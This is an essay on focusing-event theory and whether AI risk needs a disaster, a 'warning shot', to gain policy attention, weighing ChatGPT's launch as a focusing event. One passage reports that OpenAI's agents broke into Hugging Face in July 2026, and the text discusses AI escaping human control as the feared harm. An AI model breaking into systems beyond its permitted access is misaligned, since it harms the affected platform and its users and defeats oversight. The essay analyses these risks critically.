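# Focusing events and AI risk: whether public attention needs a disaster

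## What a focusing event is and how it is thought to work

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents are the standard examples. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments neglect some known dangers for years and then take them up within days. For people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the idea bears on whether the public and governments will pay attention to the risks before something goes badly wrong or only afterwards.

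The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined it strictly enough to test. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics.

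### Kingdon's three streams

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces Kingdon's framework to the 1972 "garbage can" model of how organizations make decisions. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon kept the idea of independent parts but reduced them to three "streams". The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that officials, academics and lobbyists have developed, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of who holds power, what interest groups want and what elected officials believe the national mood to be.

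Policy seldom changes while the streams are separate. A city may have a weak bridge and a costed plan to replace it, but if voters have just elected a council that promised to cut spending, the bridge stays as it is. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the short period when a recognized problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest their own time and money in a proposal, use the window to present it as a solution to the current problem. Attention often moves to another subject before anyone can design a new solution, so the proposals that succeed tend to be ones that already exist.

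Focusing events belong to the problem stream, along with indicators (statistics such as accident rates) and feedback on how existing programmes are doing. Kingdon thought that indicators and feedback often fail to win attention by themselves and that a problem needs "a little push", a phrase that DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) return to when they review the concept in *During Disaster*. The push could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Kingdon also doubted that an event could do much alone. It might matter because it strengthened a worry that people already had, because later evidence confirmed the early warning it gave, or because several similar events happened close together.

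### Birkland's definition

Events are hard to count under a description that covers disasters, symbols and personal experience, so Birkland set out narrower criteria, most compactly in the 1998 article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*.

A focusing event has to be sudden. An earthquake comes without warning and a hurricane with a few days' notice, so officials, firms and campaigners have little time to decide what to say. A drought also does damage, but people can argue about it for months while it happens, and they don't all hear the news at once.

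A focusing event also has to be relatively rare. Fatal car crashes are sudden and harmful, but they happen every day, and people learn nothing new about driving from another one. An airliner crash is unusual enough to displace other news.

An event meets the criterion of harm if people can reasonably define it as harmful, or as "revealing the possibility of potentially greater future harms". Much of the dispute about AI concerns the second condition. An oil spill that kills seabirds and closes a fishery meets the first. When two airliners miss each other by fifty metres, nobody is hurt, but everyone can see what nearly happened. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was closer to the near miss, because people were mostly frightened by what a reactor might do.

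So the definition does not require a death toll, but it does require an inference from what happened to something worse. Opponents can dispute that inference much more easily than they can dispute that a beach is covered in oil. The phrase "reasonably defined" also means that somebody has to define the event in these terms and other people have to find that definition reasonable.

Birkland also required that the harm, actual or possible, fall on a definable place or "community of interest". A spill on one stretch of coast gives reporters somewhere to go and residents a common grievance. A community of interest can be scattered. Patients who took the same contaminated drug may live a thousand miles apart, but they can find one another and organize. A loss spread thinly over everybody, such as a slight rise in prices, gives no one much reason to act.

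Finally, policymakers and the public have to learn of the event at practically the same time. After an earthquake, both see the collapsed motorway that evening. But if a company privately reports a defect to its regulator and a newspaper uncovers it two years later, officials already have an explanation when the public finds out.

Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. His definition is also narrower than some others. DeLeo and colleagues point out that one school of policy research counts recessions and shifts in public opinion among its "external shocks", and another counts important court rulings. Kingdon's wording would include a symbol that hurts nobody, so one could argue that a product launch such as ChatGPT could focus attention as a disaster does. Two researchers who both report that "events drive policy"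 may therefore mean different things.

### From the event to the agenda

Normally, a subject such as oil transport is handled by its policy community, meaning the groups, officials, experts and firms that regularly take part in policy on it. Specialized committees and agencies deal with many such subjects at once, mostly out of public view. Those who benefit from current policy have an advantage because they often hear bad news first and can decide how to present it. A sudden event removes that advantage because everyone learns of it at once, and their explanation has to compete with everyone else's. The subject may also move up from the specialists to the president or to Congress as a whole, who can attend to only a few matters at a time.

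Reporters then go to the scene and send back images that come to symbolize the whole problem, such as an oil-soaked bird or a pair of cooling towers behind a row of houses. These images greatly help groups that want change, because the groups do not have to invent the symbols or pay to spread them.

The groups then try to use the event, which Birkland calls mobilization. They recruit members, sue, lobby and send witnesses to hearings, often as part of an advocacy coalition, a set of people and organizations in the policy community who share aims and work together. They generally argue that the event exposed a policy failure and was more than bad luck. If no organized group cares about a hazard, an event can fill the news for a week without anyone raising it at a committee hearing.

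Firms and agencies that are content with present policy try to keep the event from widening into a larger dispute, a response called issue containment. They may call it a freak accident, blame one careless captain, or argue that the existing rules worked. DeLeo and colleagues note that the claim that nobody could have foreseen the event is particularly persuasive, because it shifts the blame from human failing to chance. Suddenness can therefore help both sides, since it deprives these firms and agencies of time to prepare but also gives them an excuse.

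If containment fails, the discussion may shift to other topics. A hearing on one oil spill may become a hearing on who should pay for clean-ups, and then on how companies build tankers. The groups that pushed for the hearing do not control where the discussion goes. DeLeo and colleagues describe how, after school shootings in the United States, rival advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem, partly to crowd out everyone else's. The shootings take up much of the agenda but do not often lead to policy changes.

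That example shows why a claim that an event "had an effect" should specify the effect. Attention means that people read, search and talk about the subject. Mobilization means that groups act on it. A place on the institutional agenda means that a government body is actively considering it, and changed policy means a new law, rule or official practice. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, also divided agendas into levels. The widest is the agenda universe, which contains every idea that anyone might raise. The systemic agenda covers what the public thinks deserves the government's attention. The institutional agenda is shorter, and the decision agenda, which holds matters about to be decided, is shorter still, and most subjects never reach it.

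An event can produce one of the four outcomes without producing the next. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 led to a new law and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, while the results of Three Mile Island were much less concrete.

A legislature can pass a law after a disaster without learning from it. Researchers in this field distinguish instrumental learning, in which a government adjusts the tools it already uses, from social learning, in which it rethinks what the problem is and what causes it. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes.

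### How Birkland measured it

Birkland tested these ideas using testimony to the US Congress. For each witness's testimony at a hearing, Birkland coded whether it addressed a particular event or the problem in general, and scored its tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The data covered 1960 to 1990 for earthquakes and hurricanes, 1968 to 1990 for oil spills, and 1977 to 1990 for nuclear accidents.

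A fisherman who told a committee in 1989 what the Exxon Valdez spill had done to the season's catch would be giving event-centred testimony, but a naval architect who explained how tankers fail in general would not. A high share of event-centred testimony suggests that events drive discussion of the subject, and the tone of testimony gives some idea of whether critics or defenders are doing most of the talking. If event-centred testimony surges as the tone becomes more negative, critics have probably mobilized and defenders have probably failed to contain the issue.

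Hearings are part of the institutional agenda, so they measure government attention more directly than a count of headlines would. Witness lists are also a fair record of mobilization because they show who turned up.

It also has several weaknesses. Committees choose their witnesses, so a run of hostile testimony may reflect a hostile chair as much as an angry public. An average tone near zero could come from witnesses with no strong views or from two equal camps that strongly disagree. Congressional hearings miss what happens in agencies, courts and state governments, which do much of the regulating of hazards. They also don't show whether a law will follow, since Congress can hold hearings on a subject for a decade without passing one.

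The nuclear series covers only fourteen years and two famous accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so any generalization from it rests on very few cases. All four series are American and end before most people had heard of the internet.

### Later refinements

Later researchers have mostly made more modest claims about focusing events. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, stress that not every event works as a focusing event and that the concept remains underdeveloped, with few researchers studying how such events unfold. Research by O'Donovan (2017), on which DeLeo and colleagues rely, suggests that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates over several events, sometimes including events in neighbouring places, rather than after a single event. Kingdon suspected something similar in 1984.

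COVID-19 only partly fits the definition of a focusing event. Many commentators called the pandemic one, and DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked it against each criterion. It was rare and plainly harmful. But it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, since almost a month passed between China's report of a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency. It was global, so the harm was not concentrated. Health officials also knew about it before the public did. The *New York Times* first reported on the virus on January 6, and widespread coverage began only in February and March.

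Although the pandemic failed most of the test, it took over the agenda much as a focusing event would. The group modelled mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters, from 1995 to 2020. They estimated that each additional 1.7 million or so COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. These figures are probably too low, because they appear to have been read directly from the model's coefficients. In a model of this type, the coefficient for the *Record* would normally imply a doubling. The group had only nine months of pandemic data, and they warn that attention might well fade.

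A smaller result from the same model is relevant to the phrase about greater future harms. The avian influenza that spread from 2003 never infected more than 120 people a year, but about eight extra cases in a quarter were associated with a 32% rise in entries in the *Record*. The model found no clear effect on the *Times*. Congress seems to have been reacting to what the virus might become. This suggests that legislators will sometimes take up a danger that is still mostly hypothetical, even without a surge in newspaper coverage. But this is one coefficient, and bird flu was a slow scare that lasted for years, so it does not show that a sudden event without victims would have the same effect.

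Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. Nearly all paid for relief or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none was meant to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, because statistics that worsen fast enough can act like a shock. They sorted disease outbreaks by how quickly cases build up and how long the problem lasts.

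| | Lasts weeks or a couple of months | Lasts many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases build up slowly** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little notice from US policymakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare, and adjustments to existing arrangements |
| **Cases build up fast** | SARS in 2003, and most natural disasters: a sharp rise in attention that soon fades, with little learning | COVID-19: long-lasting attention and several policy windows, used mainly for relief |

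The classic focusing event is in the lower left of the table, and the group expects little learning from it because it drops off the institutional agenda so quickly. An outbreak can also move from one box to another, for example when a slow scare suddenly speeds up.

Not all researchers have adopted these distinctions. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's framework, but only 334 that said in their abstracts that they applied or tested it. They also repeated an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. For example, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, whose abstract appeared in May 2026, treats COVID-19 as a prime example of a focusing event, five years after Birkland and colleagues argued that it did not fit the concept.

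That study uses Google searches to compare public interest in 18 hurricanes: six from before the pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Interest was significantly lower in both later periods, which the study attributes to a flood of information and misinformation and to political polarization. Six storms per period is a small sample, given how much hurricanes differ in strength and in whom they hit, and searches measure only attention. But if the result holds up, a disaster now draws less attention than a similar one did a decade ago, and testimony from before 1990 may overstate the effect of the next one.

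## The view that AI risk needs a disaster to hold attention

Many people who worry about advanced AI believe governments will do nothing about it until it has killed people. In *Warning Shots*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2026) reports that they often take this for granted and have in mind something like Chernobyl or the September 11 attacks. People in AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an event short of global catastrophe that makes extreme future risk believable. Krueger thinks the public and politicians can grasp the danger without one, but there is a serious case that they need one.

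### How the argument runs

The feared harm is abstract and in the future. Companies may build AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue aims nobody intended. People may then be unable to stop them, and in the worst case everyone dies. To take this seriously, a politician has to accept a chain of reasoning about machines that do not exist yet, while existing ones mostly seem useful. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a mid-2026 essay that calls for an immediate halt to frontier AI development, gives this contrast between present and future harms as part of the reason so many people are waiting for more evidence.

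A future harm also has none of the victims, places and images that an oil spill gives campaigners. If people lost control of AI, the harm would fall on everyone, so no town or group has a special grievance now. Campaigners have to take their images from films such as *The Terminator*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think these films make the idea of losing control of AI familiar but also make it seem like fiction to audiences.

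Warnings about AI therefore compete badly with problems that people can already see. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. People can sincerely worry about AI and never raise it with a member of Congress, and the argument that AI risk needs a disaster is about this gap between concern and action.

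The argument's last step is that only a concrete event can remove the doubt, because people then no longer have to trust a forecast. A reader who replied to Krueger's essay argued that people change their emotional beliefs when something visceral happens, and that they learn little from history and even less from abstract predictions. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* makes a similar argument about institutions, citing Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Less than a year later, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put billions of dollars into American education. By 1959, the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, had tripled.

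Two cyberattacks give some support to the idea that people respond to what they can see and feel. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company suspended its operations. The American attack was technically less sophisticated and caused no physical damage, but it led to petrol queues, panic buying and direct White House involvement. The Ukrainian attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that visible disruption to everyday life matters more than technical sophistication. Distance could also explain some of the difference, since Americans had more reason to notice a fuel shortage at home than a power cut in Ukraine.

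The argument is weakest in its last step. The earlier steps show that warnings start at a disadvantage, but not that only a disaster can overcome it. Sputnik drew attention without killing anyone, and Congress took up avian influenza when it had infected some people but was still mostly a future danger. The reader who replied to Krueger thought a vivid fictional scenario might be visceral enough. The argument does make it plausible that people need something they can see and cannot easily explain away. A disaster could provide that, but these examples do not show that nothing else could.

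### Who has said so

John Sherman, a broadcaster who started a podcast about AI risk in late 2023, put the view bluntly: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." He wanted this warning shot to come within the year. The remark probably dates from 2025. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, had appointed him director of public engagement around the middle of that year. He had left the post by the time other writers on AI governance were quoting the remark, so it is not good evidence of CAIS's position.

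At a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recounted what the chief executive of an AI company had said in private. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said the executive had described the scenarios as so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. Russell did not name the executive, so readers cannot check the wording or ask what the executive meant.

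NDTV also attributes to Russell the view that only a disaster on this scale could get world leaders to act, but Russell's quoted words do not go that far. Russell was repeating what somebody else said, and then appealed to governments to recognize the risks early and set an acceptable level for each kind of harm. That appeal would make little sense if Russell were sure that governments would ignore it.

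In early 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, made a comparison that sounds similar but supports a different conclusion. It was to the *Hindenburg*, a German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, and film of the fire was shown around the world. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports that Wooldridge told the *Guardian* that airships were "a dead technology from that point on" and that AI ran a real risk of a similar moment. The interview appeared around the time of Wooldridge's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) at the Royal Society on February 18. In RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), from March 10, Wooldridge went further and predicted that such a failure will happen, because companies are rushing products to market. Possible examples included a lethal software update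 for self-driving cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems.

Wooldridge fears that a disaster would make the public lose trust in a promising technology. Wooldridge did not argue that governments need a disaster before they will take AI risk seriously, and described chatbots as "glorified spreadsheets", which is far from the idea of machines that could take control. The airship comparison gives some support to one premise of the argument, that a single filmed failure can change how people see a whole technology. It is much weaker evidence about regulation, since Wooldridge described a collapse of interest in airships.

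All three made these remarks before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most statements that there has been no AI disaster also predate the intrusion, so they are not evidence about what has happened since. Krueger wrote after the intrusion and counted it among "less harmful warning shots", but still described people who expect or hope for a deadly one.

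### Predicting a disaster and hoping for one

A person can predict that governments will act only after a disaster and still dread one. Hoping for a disaster adds to that factual claim a judgment that the harm would be worth it. Sherman clearly expressed a hope, but the unnamed chief executive may not have. The executive may have meant "best case" the way a surgeon might call losing a leg the best outcome left, without wanting the patient to lose it.

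Krueger finds it "grim" that many people say they hope for a warning shot, and imagines campaigners having to explain that they knew people were in danger but assumed the public was too stupid to understand until some had died. The objection is partly to the deaths and partly to the contempt for the people whose minds the deaths are supposed to change. Hoping for a warning shot is also somewhat self-defeating, because a campaign to stop AI from killing people would be relying on AI to kill some.

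One can defend the hope by arguing that a disaster that killed thousands would be much less bad than a later one that killed everyone, if those were the only alternatives. This defense works only if governments would not act without the smaller disaster, if it led them to adopt policies that prevented the larger one, and if it stayed small. People who expect AI to escape human control have little basis for assuming that a disaster would stay small. If governments responded badly or not at all, the victims would have died without making anyone safer. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response, and that policymakers should therefore not wait for one.

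The objection is stronger against the chief executive than against Sherman, because a podcaster has little influence over whether an AI system causes a disaster. The head of an AI company can spend more on safety, delay a product or publicly ask for regulation, and would share responsibility if the company's system caused the harm. Even on the charitable reading, an executive who expects regulation only after a disaster still has to explain what the company is doing to prevent one.

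### Why extinction warnings have not mobilized people

Trippenbach and Scala want a public movement for AI regulation, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written with colleagues at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, they argue that warnings about extinction have not created one. Their main example is the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, organized by CAIS, which they consider the most successful attempt so far to draw public attention to the danger. They found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the statement, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and an international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine.

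In a test of messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize respondents, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, and a disaster might remove only some of the barriers they describe. The first is that people engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. A disaster could well help with this, because people could imagine themselves or their children among the victims. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve as fast as some researchers expect. A disaster would show what a system had done, but it would not make the growth any easier to understand. The third comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death become defensive and cling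 to their existing worldview. A disaster that killed many people would be such a reminder, so if the theory is right, some people might dismiss the danger just as they dismiss the warnings.

The paper's strongest support for the disaster view is in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. The film affected public opinion and policy even though it too depicted a catastrophe that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by pointing out that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On this account, a warning about the end of the world worked because the audience already knew what a smaller catastrophe of that kind looked like. The explanation is plausible, but they came up with it to account for a single film whose success they already knew about.

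They recommend campaigning on the harms that people already see around them, such as lost jobs and damage to children's mental health, and do not argue that a disaster is necessary. The search data suggest that one death with a name and a family can interest the public more than a statement about the whole species, so concreteness seems more important than scale. But searches measure curiosity and a message test measures what people say they would do, so neither can show how people would behave after a large AI accident. The paper also appeared in November 2025, and Krueger reports that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026.

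### Which events officials noticed

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides earlier evidence from 63 AI policy documents that the US federal government published or selected between 2016 and 2020. Schiff, a political scientist, went through about 2,300 pages and coded each relevant paragraph for the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. The study divided events and indicators into "traditional" ones, on subjects such as economic growth, technical progress, military competition and expert views, and "transformative" ones, on social and ethical matters, including protests, scandals and disasters.

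| | Total mentions | Share that were traditional | Documents with a traditional one | Documents with a transformative one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Focusing events** | 274 | nearly 96% | 40 | 10 |
| **Indicators** | 294 | 84% | 31 | 13 |

Officials referred to events, but very rarely to ones in which AI had hurt someone. By then the press had reported on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes, but Schiff found very few of these incidents in the documents. Warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either.

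The missing warnings fit the view that experts cannot hold the government's attention by themselves. The missing incidents are harder to explain on that view, because they had real victims and officials still passed over them. The incidents may have been too small or too scattered to count as a disaster, but anyone who argues this should say in advance how large a disaster has to be. Otherwise they can dismiss every harm that fails to attract attention as too small, and no evidence could count against the view.

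Schiff found that 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics, almost as many as discussed innovation. Officials had evidently taken up the subject without a disaster to prompt them, although their broad statements about ethics often did not lead to specific policies.

Most of the documents in the study come from the executive branch, and Schiff acknowledges that agencies may be less inclined than legislators to bring up scandals. Schiff did all the coding alone and used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. The documents end two years before ChatGPT, and Schiff looked mainly for social and ethical harms, not a loss of control over AI. The period included no large AI disaster, so the study cannot show what officials would have done after one. The events they did mention were mostly about what AI could do, who was adopting it and which country was ahead.

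## The view that launches and capability announcements already do the work

Schiff found that US officials rarely wrote about AI's victims and often wrote about what AI could do. If other policymakers are similar, they may not need a disaster to react to, because AI companies regularly make capability announcements. These are product launches or disclosures that show what an AI system can do without themselves doing notable harm. The usual example is OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a year, governments held an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, although no AI accident had prompted them.

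### A focusing event that helped the companies

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, describe the launch of ChatGPT and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event. They use Kingdon's three streams framework, which lets them count an event that hurt nobody as a focusing event. But they think it mainly helped Big Tech by speeding up a concentration of power that had already begun.

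A National University of Singapore poster about the article lists academics and the media in the problem stream, consultants and administrators in the policy stream, and parties and legislators in the politics stream. Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies now work in all three. These companies play a growing part in research, sell governments digital tools that make policies cheaper to carry out, and spend heavily on lobbying. The article also adds a technology stream, in which the companies mostly pursue their own interests.

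After an oil spill, the oil company has to compete with others to define the problem, but when a chatbot surprises a government, officials may have to ask the company that built it to explain it. That company can also propose rules to them and sell them subscriptions.

In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) later gave such companies their own name because, unlike Kingdon's ordinary policy entrepreneurs, they operate across every stream and stage of policymaking. According to an August 2026 feature from NUS, the group had expected more clashes between governments and the companies, but saw what Taeihagh calls "symbiosis", as governments came to rely on the companies' models. Taeihagh still thinks a public backlash can stop the companies from getting their way.

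The argument explains how an event can draw much attention to an industry and leave it stronger. It is harder to show that ChatGPT's launch had this effect. The largest technology companies were gaining power well before November 2022, and OpenAI was not yet one of them, although Microsoft was a major investor. To say that the launch accelerated the trend, one needs some idea of how fast those companies would have gained power without it.

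### ChatGPT against Birkland's criteria

Birkland's criteria are stricter than Kingdon's, but ChatGPT meets some of them easily.

| Criterion | The launch of ChatGPT | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | The public had no warning, though OpenAI chose the day | Yes |
| **Uncommon** | No earlier AI product had drawn so many people so quickly | Yes, but later launches are routine |
| **Harmful, or revealing possible greater harm** | Little direct harm at first, and much argument about what might follow | Disputed |
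| **Concentrated in a place or community** | Users all over the world, but writers, teachers and artists shared a grievance | Partly |
| **Known to public and policymakers together** | Anyone could try it on the same day, though specialists already knew the technology | Mostly |

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) cites Birkland and argues that a staged launch can become a focusing event just as an accident can, with accidents drawing attention to a technology's risks and impressive feats to its potential. The paper also suggests three reasons why ChatGPT had a much bigger effect than earlier image generators: far more jobs involve writing than drawing, people find it harder to recognize machine-written text than machine-made pictures, and Microsoft soon built the technology into its existing products.

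They may overstate how carefully OpenAI staged the event. OpenAI chose the launch date, but it called the release a "research preview", and people who worked on it have since said that its popularity surprised them.

Launches come closer to meeting the community criterion than they seem to. On December 10, 2022, a Twitter user described making a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded angrily. People in those jobs live far apart, but they could find one another and organize. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. This is mobilization in Birkland's sense, although the writers were defending their pay and credits and had other grievances too.

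The case for treating ChatGPT as a focusing event therefore depends mostly on whether it revealed a greater harm to come. People saw a program that could write passable essays and computer code. A teacher could see within minutes that students might use it to cheat, and a bank could see that fraudulent emails might become more convincing. To conclude that future systems might escape human control, people also had to judge how fast AI would improve and whether companies could control it, and ChatGPT provided little evidence about either.

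A launch also differs from a near miss, after which everyone can see that a safeguard failed. ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes, but it broadly did what OpenAI had built it to do. Investigators had no accident to reconstruct, and campaigners could not easily argue that a particular policy had failed.

A more general objection is that an event most people enjoyed doesn't put the same pressure on a company as a disaster. A spill forces the company to explain itself and gives its opponents pictures to use against it. Customers of a popular product would lose something if the government restricted it, and officials who notice the launch may decide that their country needs more AI sooner.

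A defender of the view could cite Sputnik, which hurt nobody and worked as its makers intended. But Sputnik alarmed Americans because it was a rival's success. The closest parallel in 2022 was at Google, where the *New York Times* reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had issued a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to the company's search business. Google responded by hurrying out its own chatbot, so someone who fears a race to build more powerful AI would hardly say that ChatGPT's launch had served as a warning.

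### How much attention the launch drew

Media attention to AI clearly rose after ChatGPT's launch. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. The abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the body of the paper gives an average of 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 after, a little over a sixfold rise. The lower figure is better because the monthly averages add up to the size of the dataset.

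The study used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a theft. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Combined with the growth in coverage, this works out at roughly 50 such articles a month before the launch and 380 after it. Most of the increase in danger-related articles therefore came from the growth in AI coverage overall.

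The tone changed more than those percentages reflect. Two annotators read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it or neither. One judged AI the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the change came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to the risks of AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences.

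The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, rose from 15 to 100 after the launch. The more extreme worries therefore reached a larger audience, but these articles still made up about 1.9% of the coverage.

Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused every change. The later six months also included a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing more powerful models. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and this could partly explain why only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before the launch.

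On Twitter, people were more curious than afraid. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from 1.6 million users, covering the period from its launch to February 1, 2023. About 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% positive, which leaves about 18% negative. Programmers and other technical workers tended to join the discussion early. People whose jobs require a lot of writing tended to join later and were less likely to post positive tweets.

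The discussion grew more critical over time, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute mainly to sceptical newcomers rather than early enthusiasts changing their minds. Their supporting regression compares each user's average stance with when that user joined. Later arrivals were less positive, but averaging each user's stance hides any change of opinion over time. Twitter users also differ from the general public, and the researchers used one of OpenAI's own models to judge whether tweets were favourable to ChatGPT. The model's labels matched those of human checkers 87% of the time.

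If critics do arrive late, that weakens the idea that a launch focuses everyone's attention at once. The people who first explained ChatGPT to the public were disproportionately those who expected to benefit from it, whereas after an oil spill, people harmed by it, such as fishermen, are present from the first day.

News and tweets measure only public attention. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the institutional agenda. It compares debates about AI from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Singapore parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion rose steeply in all four after the launch, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise.

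The four legislatures took up different problems, however. American politicians emphasized defence, Singapore's talked about the economy and workers' skills, and members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical rules. Swiss politicians said comparatively little, mostly about regulation. ChatGPT seems to have put AI on the agenda without defining the problem, so politicians could connect AI to their existing concerns. Suter and colleagues studied how speakers framed AI, whereas Birkland coded whether testimony addressed a particular event. A rise in speeches about AI after November 2022 is weaker evidence of an event-driven debate than a rise in speeches about ChatGPT's release would be.

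Politicians contributed little to the newspaper debate about AI in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles, 74 of which were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of those, people in business 15 and politicians 14. The number of articles grew quickly from January 2023, with the largest increase in those about short-term risks, such as bias or lost jobs.

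Eleven of the 74 articles argued about long-term or existential risk. No politician wrote any of them, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. The numbers are small, and the paper's breakdown of risk by type of author does not quite match its totals. Still, the Swedish case counts somewhat against Khanal and colleagues, since about twice as many of the articles came from universities as from companies. But opinion pages are only one way to gain influence, and companies that can get a meeting with a minister may not need them.

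### How long it lasted and what policy followed

The first burst of interest on Twitter was short. Volume fell around mid-December 2022, then rose again in January when a second round of company news, about Microsoft's interest in OpenAI and a paid version of ChatGPT, renewed attention. Attention to a disaster fades unless another one happens, but AI companies can release something new every few months. Each release is less unusual than the last, though, so the effect should weaken over time.

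Ryazanov and colleagues stopped counting in May 2023, while coverage was still high, and the parliamentary record runs to 2024. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) recalls 2025 as a period when some governments moved towards deregulation, but reports that by June 2026 this "regulatory winter" seemed to be thawing into what some people called a "regulatory spring". Together, these sources suggest that the launch and its successors held governments' attention for about two years. That is long for a focusing event, but much of the attention went to an industry that kept producing news.

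Governments did act in those two years. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* identifies the first international initiatives on generative AI as the G7's Hiroshima process, reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

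Britain is the clearest example of a government changing its approach. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that the model releases of late 2022 and early 2023 led to widespread concern about "existential threats", and that the British government changed course in response to this perceived crisis. On this account, the chatbot's launch mattered because it made people ready to listen to warnings. Experts and company executives supplied the idea of extinction over the following months, so one cannot credit the chatbot alone with the summit.

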